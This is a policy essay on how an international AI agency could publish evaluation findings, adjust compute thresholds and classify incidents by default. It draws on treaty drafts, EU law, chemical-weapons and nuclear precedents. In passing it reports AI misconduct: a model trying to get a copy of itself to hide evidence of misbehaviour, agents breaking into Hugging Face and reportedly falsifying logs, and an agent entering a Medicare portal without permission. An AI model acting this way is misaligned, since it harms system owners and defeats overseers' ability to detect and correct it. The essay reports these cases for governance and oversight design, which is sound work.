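Companies have good reasons to resist publication by default. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR understood informally that these staff were checking for confidential information, and says its conclusions did not change. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

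An agency couldn't give a company that power and still call its findings independent. But METR thinks it is valuable for developers to share technical details in confidence. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A company that expected publication by default might share only what the treaty required. The comment period should therefore let developers mark trade secrets for removal. The secretariat should decide what counts as a trade secret, and a company shouldn't be able to remove a conclusion by calling it secret.

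The security objection applies even to findings that contain no dangerous detail. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests of developing software attacks. Defenders benefit from that warning, but criminals can also learn from it which free model to download. Keeping the test method in an annex would not prevent this, because the result would still be public. Publication still seems better in this case, because criminals can test the model themselves, while many of the businesses that use it never will. The argument for publication is weaker when outsiders would struggle to discover a capability on their own. Such a finding could stay in the annex until the developer had fixed the problem.

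Damage to a company's reputation is the hardest harm to reverse. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, and CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July. If an official finding wrongly described Z.ai's model as dangerous, investors could lose billions before the secretariat issued a correction, and customers who left might not come back.

Attaching a dissent would help less than it seems, because people repeat numbers without their caveats. After ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The public would be even less likely to hear about a dissent on page 40 of a report than about the difference in harnesses.

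The secretariat could reduce this risk by putting the disputed range in the first sentence of a finding and refusing to issue a single headline score when reasonable methods give different results. For a finding that could seriously damage a company, it should also have a second team repeat the test before the comment period starts. That would delay some correct warnings, so the secretariat should be able to publish a preliminary finding before the repeat test when a dangerous release is only days away.

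## Changes to compute thresholds

Unlike an evaluation finding, a compute threshold applies before training starts, when there is no model to test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead uses the amount of training computation, which is much easier to define and measure.

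Each year, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit becomes less strict over time. Small reductions that only offset this are good candidates to take effect by default. Larger reductions and most increases are political choices about how much risk to accept, so they should require a vote.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Better data, training methods and model designs let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. Then t years after states agree on a limit L, a training run at that limit can achieve what would originally have taken

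L × g^t

operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the history of language models, that g is about 3.

If training efficiency triples each year and every change to a 10^24 FLOP limit needs ratification, which takes two years, efficiency will grow 3^2 = 9 times before a change takes effect. Developers could then obey the limit and still train models that would once have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If changes instead take effect by default after 90 days, efficiency will grow by a factor of 3^(90/365), or about 1.3. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the factors are 36 for ratification and about 1.6 for the default procedure. To keep the original standard after two years, the agency would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate and 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP at the faster one.

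After a ninefold gain in efficiency, the compute limit allows what a limit nine times higher would have allowed before, but this doesn't make a model nine times as dangerous.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Threefold is an average of past progress, and sixfold is only an assumption about a faster future. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years of average progress. A treaty could slow progress by restricting research into algorithms, as their draft would, and AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

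This uncertainty strengthens the case for a short procedure. If capability per FLOP grows anywhere from twofold to tenfold a year, it could increase by a factor of 4 to 100 during a two-year ratification, and nobody could choose a sensible limit that far ahead. Over 90 days it would increase by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8, so an agency that could adjust its limit every few months would not need to forecast well.

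### Three limits and a thirty-day clause

The institute's draft, published in November 2025, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Governments must report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve them in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. An agency with milder aims might only require reporting above such thresholds, but it would have the same trouble keeping them current.

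These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by then. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to allow for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

The draft allows the technical staff to make routine changes to the limits, subject to a veto by any member of a council that starts with only the United States and China. The director-general can change a limit immediately where "inaction poses a security risk", but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

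Under this expiry clause, a change both starts and ends by default. Suppose the secretariat learns of a training method as important as the transformer, and the director-general cuts the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day. If the council has made no decision after thirty days, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP even though the new method still exists, and developers can then use it in training runs up to that limit.

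The clause does little about ordinary progress. At the threefold annual rate, efficiency grows by only about 9% in thirty days, which is too little to be an emergency. A sudden jump could be one, but its effect would outlast the temporary cut to the threshold, so the director-general would have a month to persuade the council to make the cut permanent.

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has another version of the treaty. Under Article III of that version, the change also lasts thirty days, but a majority of the council members present and voting can extend it. One government couldn't end the change by withholding approval, but the change would still lapse if the council did nothing.

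*Article IV*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, also has a default rule that favours developers. If a government reports a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run is approved by default unless the agency responds within thirty days or gives notice that it needs more time. This protects developers from a slow secretariat. But every cut in the reporting threshold would send more reports to the same staff, who might become overloaded and let risky runs through by missing the deadline.

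The emergency clause needs tighter wording. It does not require an urgent change to be a reduction. It also allows the director-general to issue the same order again on the thirty-first day, which would make a temporary power permanent. The clause has no provision for training runs already under way when the limit falls, so a developer could lose most of what it spent on a run that was legal when it began.

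The draft is stronger on evidence, because it lets the technical staff test models that developers have trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits need revising. Any dispute about scoring or test harnesses would then become a dispute about the threshold, so the secretariat should base each change on a published finding that includes any dissents.

### The European Union's three-month objection period

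The European Union already has a default procedure for amending a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page on the EU's AI law, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption brings extra duties for the developer but no ban. The Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

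Article 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (*Chapter XI*) sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the amendment as a "delegated act", and simultaneously notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. Either body can object within three months, and the amendment takes effect only if neither does. The full clause, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets either body extend the period by three months. The amendment can take effect sooner if both bodies tell the Commission that they won't object.

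Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's amendment by objecting. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority, so no government can block an amendment alone.

A copy of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act stored on 3 September 2026 still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, so it seems no amendment to the figure had taken effect by then. The Commission may have been preparing one, or may have thought the figure was still right. Default adoption shortens only the last part of the process, after somebody has decided that the number is out of date and proposed another.

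The instruction to reflect the state of the art could also justify either raising or lowering the threshold. Better algorithms make models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But if ordinary models come to exceed the threshold, the Commission might want to raise it so that the extra duties apply only to the leading models.

An outdated compute threshold does less harm in the EU than it would in a treaty that bans training. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it decides the model has capabilities equivalent to those above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An agency that wants to prevent dangerous training can't rely on this, because no one can examine the model until after it has been trained.

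### How the chemical weapons treaty added Novichoks

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for a worldwide agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from it. An ordinary amendment to the convention must be approved by a majority of all member states, with none voting against, and then ratified by every state that voted for it. A simpler procedure covers technical and administrative changes to the annexes, and all changes to the lists of chemicals that inspectors monitor.

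Under the simpler procedure, a member state sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The OPCW's council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If it recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a member state objects within another 90 days. The change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, although the council can recommend a different period. Without an objection, the process can take about a year.

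A single objection stops the proposal from being adopted by default and sends it to the next conference of all member states. Under Article VIII of the convention, the conference decides matters of substance by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, so an objector can delay the proposal but cannot veto it alone.

The lists didn't change for more than twenty years after the convention took effect in 1997. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what prompted the first change. Published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists had worked on Novichoks, a class of nerve agents more toxic than those on the list. But the issue reached the OPCW's agenda only after March 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain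 accused Russia, which denied it. The OPCW's scientific advisers later recommended considering whether to update the list.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichoks. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

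Russia's proposal, submitted on 29 November 2018, also met an objection. The OPCW's council examined it on 25 February 2019. The conference's decision, the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), records that a member state objected within the 90 days but doesn't name it. Russia then consulted with the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, joined by OPCW staff, and submitted a modified text on 24 September. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

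The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 556 days after Russia submitted its proposal. If the council had recommended the proposal in February 2019 and nobody had objected, it would have taken effect under the same time limits in late November 2019, more than six months earlier.

A compute threshold would have become much less effective in that time. The next table applies the two growth rates to each procedure. The EU periods start when the Commission notifies the two bodies, so they exclude the months the Commission spends on drafting and consultation.

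| Procedure | Time until the change takes effect | Growth in capability per FLOP at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| EU amendment with an extension | 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Chemical list, no objection | About 12 months | About 3 times | About 6 times |
| Russia's chemical proposal | About 18 months | 5.3 times | 15 times |

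An AI agency would therefore need a shorter timetable than the one used for chemicals. It could keep the same sequence of steps but allow, for example, sixty days for objections and thirty days' notice before a new limit applies.

The right to object gave the four governments time to negotiate an outcome that no state opposed. But hardly any legitimate business needs a nerve agent, so governments lose little by adding one to a list. A government that objected to a lower compute limit might demand an exemption for its own developers in return for dropping its objection. Kelle also treats the agreement as unusual, calling it a "temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock".

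Delay is also less dangerous for a list of chemicals than for a compute limit. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) includes a statement that the lists do not define chemical weapons. The lists identify chemicals for inspection, and the convention's general ban covers unlisted poisons too. Using a Novichok as a weapon was therefore already illegal in 2018. But a training run just below a compute limit is usually legal, even if the limit is old.

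### A band for small changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the simpler procedure only for technical or administrative changes to its annexes, and it excludes some sensitive rules, including those on surprise inspections. States can still disagree about what counts as technical, and the conference then has to settle this. A compute threshold is a number, so drafters could avoid much of this argument by defining a small change as one within a certain range.

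Suppose states vote for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and allow the secretariat to lower it by default to as little as a tenth of that, 10^23 FLOP. The treaty should measure this band from the limit states last voted for. If the band were measured from the current limit, the secretariat could cut the limit by a factor of three every 90 days, reducing it about 81-fold in a year without a vote.

A tenfold band would keep up with average progress for about 25 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, and for about 15 months if it grew sixfold. States would then have to vote for a new threshold or let the limit loosen as efficiency kept growing. A jump as large as the transformer's would use up most of the band at once, leaving room to cut the threshold further by a factor of only about 1.4.

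The secretariat could also use the whole band immediately, whether or not algorithms had improved. To prevent this, a second condition should be that each default cut is no larger than the efficiency gain the secretariat has measured and published since the last vote. If developers now need a third as much computation for the same results, the secretariat could divide the limit by up to three. If the secretariat believes the original limit was too high, lowering it for that reason would be a new policy, which needs a vote. Efficiency measurements will be disputed too, but laboratories in other countries can repeat them.

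Even a small proportional change to the limit can have large effects if many models use similar amounts of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Cutting the limit from 6 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of only 2.4, would make new runs of all three sizes illegal. The same proportional cut would have no effect in a range where nobody trains models. The treaty could require a vote whenever more than a certain number of recent or planned runs fall between the old limit and the new one. The secretariat would know about these runs if governments had to report large runs in advance.

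A lower limit may also be harder to enforce. The institute's draft lets people keep computing power equal to 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes cheating impractical, but only about 73 days to reach 10^23. If the agency halved the allowance to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues consider a possible revision, a secret run of 10^23 FLOP would still take only about five months.

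To restore the two-year barrier, the agency would have to monitor anyone with more than one chip. Expanding monitoring this way should require a vote, even if the change that prompted it took effect by default, because it would bring inspectors to many new people and premises. The agency's ability to find small groups of chips may limit how wide the band can usefully be.

The width should also depend on what the threshold does, because a wrong change to a ban stops somebody's work, while a wrong change to a reporting threshold mostly creates paperwork. Cuts of up to a factor of ten might be reasonable for reporting and up to a factor of three for a ban, with larger cuts going to a vote. If a sudden advance made a larger cut urgent, the thirty-day clause could cover the wait for the vote. Governments might still contest the default procedure once enough money was at stake, as happened in the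 dispute over shipping emissions.

### Raising a limit and lowering it

Default adoption suits cuts to compute thresholds better than increases. Training blocked by a mistaken cut can still go ahead later, but a mistaken increase may let someone train a dangerous model, and nobody could recall its weights once they had spread. In the earlier formula, F is usually larger for an increase and M is usually larger for a cut.

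As algorithms improve, leaving compute thresholds unchanged also loosens the limits. A government that wants weaker rules can therefore get them by delaying every change, which would be easier if lowering a threshold needed an affirmative vote.

Lowering a threshold would also hurt some firms, and not only the largest. The institute's draft allows existing models to keep running, so a firm that already owns a model above the limit could keep selling it, while a firm in a country without such a model couldn't train one to compete. Latecomers might therefore be hurt most, while established American and Chinese companies gained some protection from competition. If the agency cut the reporting threshold, university laboratories and small firms would be affected first. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, and with a threshold a third as high they would have to report runs that take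 less than two and a half days on the same chips.

Threshold increases mainly benefit those with enough chips to use them. Countries without large AI companies would share the risk from more capable models but might get little of the profit. Their governments are also among the most likely to stay silent in a vote, which is another reason not to let increases take effect by default.

But if cuts take effect by default while increases need a vote, mistaken cuts could accumulate. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that their draft makes limits hard to relax, but a government with a large AI industry may refuse to join a treaty that can only become stricter. Efficiency growth offers some protection, since at the average rate developers would make up for a mistaken threefold cut in about a year. They would lose that protection if the treaty's own research restrictions stopped algorithms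 from improving.

The secretariat could be allowed to reverse its own cuts by default, but never to raise the limit above the figure that states last voted for. Reversing a cut still carries some risk, because the old limit would permit more capable models than it did before. The secretariat should therefore have to show that its efficiency measurement was wrong, and complaints from developers about the cost wouldn't be enough.

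An expiry clause would let a limit rise again without a vote, though it seems a simpler protection against mistaken cuts. A cut within the band should therefore stay in force until the secretariat corrects it or states vote to change it. An emergency cut below the band could still expire after thirty days, but the limit should then return to the bottom of the band, not to its old level. Suppose the director-general cut a limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP and the council failed to act. If the secretariat had measured a tenfold gain in efficiency, the limit would rise to 10^23 FLOP. If the measured gain were smaller, the limit would rise further.

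## Incident classifications

Unlike a compute threshold, an incident classification is made after something has gone wrong, and its severity level determines the response. A low level might only require recording the event in a register. A higher one might require the secretariat to warn every member, call a council meeting or open an inquiry. A provisional classification is a strong candidate for default adoption, as long as it triggers nothing more serious than these steps and doesn't assign fault.

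An incident's severity is easy to confuse with blame for it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Both can be right because Albanese was judging the conduct, while Marles was judging the harm it caused.

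An AI agent may cause an incident by pursuing an ordinary task in a way nobody intended, or because somebody told it to attack. Investigators can often estimate the damage within days but may need months to establish the cause, and governments may never agree on who is to blame. If an agency waited for the damage, cause and blame to be settled before issuing a warning, the warning would come too late.

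### Nuclear accidents, which states rate themselves

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The country where the event happens chooses the level, and the IAEA passes the rating on to other countries.

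On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident at level 4. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the highest level, on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had already put the accident at level 6 on 15 March.

The rating rose in April because the regulator had only then estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. It put the release at 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), while another Japanese body put it at 630,000. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so both estimates led to the same rating despite differing by a factor of 1.7. This makes a coarse scale useful, because early numbers are nearly always wrong.

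Under self-rating, the government with the best access to the plant rated the accident, and no other country had to accuse Japan of anything. But the highest rating came a month late, from a regulator with reasons to hope for a lower one, and many people took the change to mean that the accident was getting worse. The delay would have done more harm if protection had depended on the rating, but on 12 March, when the official rating was still 4, Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

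Self-rating would also be awkward for AI because an incident can involve several countries, whereas a nuclear accident starts at a plant in one. In the Medicare case, the developer was American and the portal Australian, and an agent's servers could be in a third country. Each government could claim the right to choose the incident's level, or leave it to the others.

### Disease outbreaks, which the WHO rates

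Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an outbreak an international emergency without a vote by states or the affected country's consent. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be such an emergency. Under Article 12, the director-general consults that government. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the director-general asks a committee of outside experts for advice and then decides. The recommendations that follow are not binding and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

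This procedure can produce a decision even when the experts are split. In July 2022 nine members of the committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

Politics can still influence emergency declarations that don't require a vote. The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, after almost 1,000 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages in which officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Governments have reason to fear a declaration. After the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, many countries ignored its advice and restricted travel from China. A country that expects such restrictions may be slower to report its next outbreak.

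For years, the director-general of the World Health Organization could only declare an international emergency or decline to. When the emergency committee first met on COVID-19, it was divided and asked for an intermediate level of alert. Amendments in force since September 2025 instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". An AI agency would do better to start with several levels, so that its staff could issue a warning before they were sure that the most serious level applied.

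### Rating two incidents from 2026

The following scale is only an illustration.

| Level | What has happened | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system exceeded its permissions but affected nobody outside the developer | An entry in the agency's register |
| 2 | It entered or damaged somebody else's system, with limited harm | Notice to the affected states within a day |
| 3 | It did serious harm, or many agents took part in an attack | Notice to all members and a council meeting within a week |
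| 4 | People died, essential services failed, or the system is spreading and nobody can stop it | Immediate notice, a council meeting within a day and an inquiry |

The next table applies it to the Medicare case and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and from press coverage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Medicare dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The right-hand column shows the level the secretariat could have justified if it had known the same facts on the same day.

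| Incident | Date | What somebody knew | Provisional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | The company disclosed a break-in that had taken place on 11–13 July | 2, if the evidence pointed to an AI system |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents was probably responsible | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 26 August | Outside investigators reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in | 3, confirmed |
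| Medicare | 19 June | Apparently nobody knew that the agent had entered the portal | None |
| Medicare | 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 2 |
| Medicare | 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed the Australian agency that runs the portal | 2 |
| Medicare | 15 September | That agency confirmed the weakness and rated the impact "low" | 2 |

The level 3 rating for Hugging Face is debatable. It depends on the number of agents that acted together, and a rating based only on damage might be level 2. But a scale that counts only damage would miss events that went no further by luck. The nuclear scale avoids this by also rating failures of a plant's safety systems when no radiation escapes, though it can't rate them above 3 on those grounds alone. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which seems a good reason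 to treat the break-in as more than an ordinary intrusion.

The secretariat could have set that level before anyone understood the cause. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded on 26 August that they had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored. A classification issued within three days of OpenAI's own finding would have come out by 23 July, 34 days earlier. METR's explanation is important for preventing a repeat, but other companies running similar tests could have benefited from a warning in July.

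### Eighty-three days without a report

In the Medicare case, a faster vote would not have helped. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI's e-mail reached the government at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, just under 83 days later. OpenAI seems not to have known about the incident for up to 54 of those days, until it reviewed its agents' past activity. It then took at least 29 days to tell the government.

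Default adoption saves time only after the secretariat has something to classify. An agency would therefore need to require developers to report incidents within a set time of having good reason to suspect them. If OpenAI had been given five days from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 17 August, more than three weeks sooner than it did but still 59 days after the event. To suspect incidents sooner, developers would also have to monitor their agents and keep records that they could search quickly.

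An incident report has to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI e-mailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. An agency could avoid such delays with a duty officer in each country and a requirement to acknowledge every report within hours.

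Governments can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. The Australian documents show that officials worried OpenAI might go public first. One planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may only have wanted time to secure the portal, but the episode suggests that developers should report to the agency and the affected government at the same time.

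Australia has no general duty of this kind yet. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the time limit is undecided, but that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. An agency should offer similar protection, since a developer that expects punishment for reporting may choose not to look hard for incidents.

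### What counts as an incident

Any duty to report needs a definition of what to report, and the best-known definitions centre on harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 items, of which only seven are mandatory.

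The EU's AI law uses a narrower term, "serious incident". It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines that depend on the type of incident, such as two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

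These definitions fit the Medicare case badly. OpenAI told Australia that it had found no deleted data and no evidence of access to patient records. Under the OECD's wording, the event might be a hazard instead of an incident, and under the EU law it probably wouldn't be serious. But an agent gained access without permission, and its developer failed to notice for weeks. An agency that cares about loss of control should make unauthorised access reportable even if it does no measurable damage, and use the severity level to record that the harm was small.

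The United States and China have agreed to communicate about AI incidents but haven't publicly defined what counts as one. After their summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described the channel in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in the Straits Times article asked whether an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

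Later statements have added little, and there still seems to be no published threshold for using the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for closer communication on AI safety risks when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

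Experts who spoke to VOA would set that threshold differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent breaking into a Chinese statistics portal and taking nothing sensitive would require a call to Beijing under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's.

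Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't disclosed. A bilateral channel also wouldn't have helped Australia, whereas an agency's incident scale could serve all its members. The US and China could use that scale too, for example by agreeing to use their channel for any incident at level 2 or above that affects the other's territory.

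### A provisional level within three days

Incident classifications are fairly well suited to taking effect by default, judged by the five questions used to sort the agency's acts. Classifying an incident is mostly a matter of fact once the levels are clearly defined, and a late warning loses much of its value. The secretariat can correct a wrong level with a public notice. A classification describes an event, so it need not accuse a state, and it creates only duties to pass on information and attend meetings. The council would first have to approve the definitions by an affirmative vote, because deciding how many agents make an attack serious is partly a political choice.

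Under such a rule, the secretariat would send each report to the governments concerned and give them 48 hours to comment, as the health regulations do. It would issue a provisional level within 72 hours of receiving the report, even if some governments hadn't answered. The level would stand unless enough council members voted to change it and gave their reasons in writing. A single government could attach a dissent or its own rating. Japan's critics could then have seen Japan's rating of 5 next to France's 6 without waiting for either country to change its rating.

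The secretariat should routinely review and revise incident levels, perhaps after 14 days and again after 90, and sooner if important evidence arrives. Every version would remain public. Each revision would include a sentence explaining whether the event had worsened or the staff had learned more about it, which would have prevented some of the confusion over Fukushima.

A case that is still unclear after 90 days should keep its level and carry the label "unresolved". If ratings expired instead, a developer could get rid of a serious one by stalling the investigation.

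The notice has to be worded carefully to keep fault out of it. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which covers aviation, is a possible model. It says that accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents and don't apportion blame. An AI notice could similarly state as fact that OpenAI's agents entered a system without permission. A separate procedure, with its own evidence and right of reply, would address whether OpenAI was careless or its government had failed to supervise it. Readers will still draw their own conclusions, but a government can accept "level 2, cause under investigation" more easily than a finding of fault.

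The secretariat may learn to rate incidents too high, because it would face more criticism for calling a disaster minor than for issuing an unnecessary warning. After enough false alarms, though, governments would stop reading the notices. The secretariat should publish how often its provisional levels went up or down on review. If most went down, the council would have good grounds to tighten the definitions.

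### When the label itself does harm

A classification imposes no penalty, but a mistaken level 4 notice could hurt a company's investors as badly as a mistaken evaluation finding. This is a stronger objection to publishing a single alarming number than to default adoption, because a council vote would produce the same number later and give more delegates a chance to leak it first. The secretariat could reduce the damage by stating which range of levels it considers plausible and how confident it is in the level it chose. It shouldn't wait for certainty, since investors would also lose money by trading on rumours.

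Military alarm is more worrying. Suppose a power grid fails in China and the secretariat announces a level 4 incident involving an American model. Nobody may know yet whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times, said it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way in such a case. A notice marked "cause unknown" wouldn't reassure either government, and officers who already suspect an attack might read it as confirmation.

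The governments should therefore hear before the public does. For an incident at level 3 or 4 that crosses a border, the secretariat could send the affected states a confidential notice at once and publish the level a day later. Either government could use a delaying objection to postpone publication once, for another 24 hours, but it couldn't stop the confidential notice or change the level. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, the leaders of both countries should hear about it quickly. Their own channel would be a better route for that than a notice from the agency.

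A day or two of secrecy puts other organisations at risk if they are exposed to the same agents. The secretariat should be able to send them technical warnings immediately, without the severity level or the names of the countries involved.

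## Findings that a state has broken the rules

To make a compliance finding, the agency has to decide whether a government broke a promise, whereas an incident notice can leave fault open. If inspectors discover hundreds of AI chips at an undeclared site, the agency must establish what the chips were used for, decide whether that breached the treaty, and choose a response. Its findings of fact can take effect by default once the accused government has had a chance to answer them. A finding of breach should need a vote, except for a few violations that the treaty defines in measurable terms, and the response should always need one.

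### How the nuclear agency divides the work

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to divert nuclear material to making them, and IAEA inspectors verify this through checks called safeguards. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) describes how a team for each country compares inspection results, satellite images and other information with what the government has declared. The secretariat then draws a conclusion each year without a vote by member states. It can also report that it can't reach a conclusion, as it did for 2025 about Iran's previously declared nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

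Governments decide whether the facts amount to a breach. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must tell the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report that non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

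Staff and governments use their judgement throughout this process, although the text makes it sound almost automatic. In 1993 inspectors found a 60-gram discrepancy between North Korea's nuclear material and what the country had reported. This was below the secretariat's technical cut-off of 100 grams, and staff argued at length before they told the director-general.

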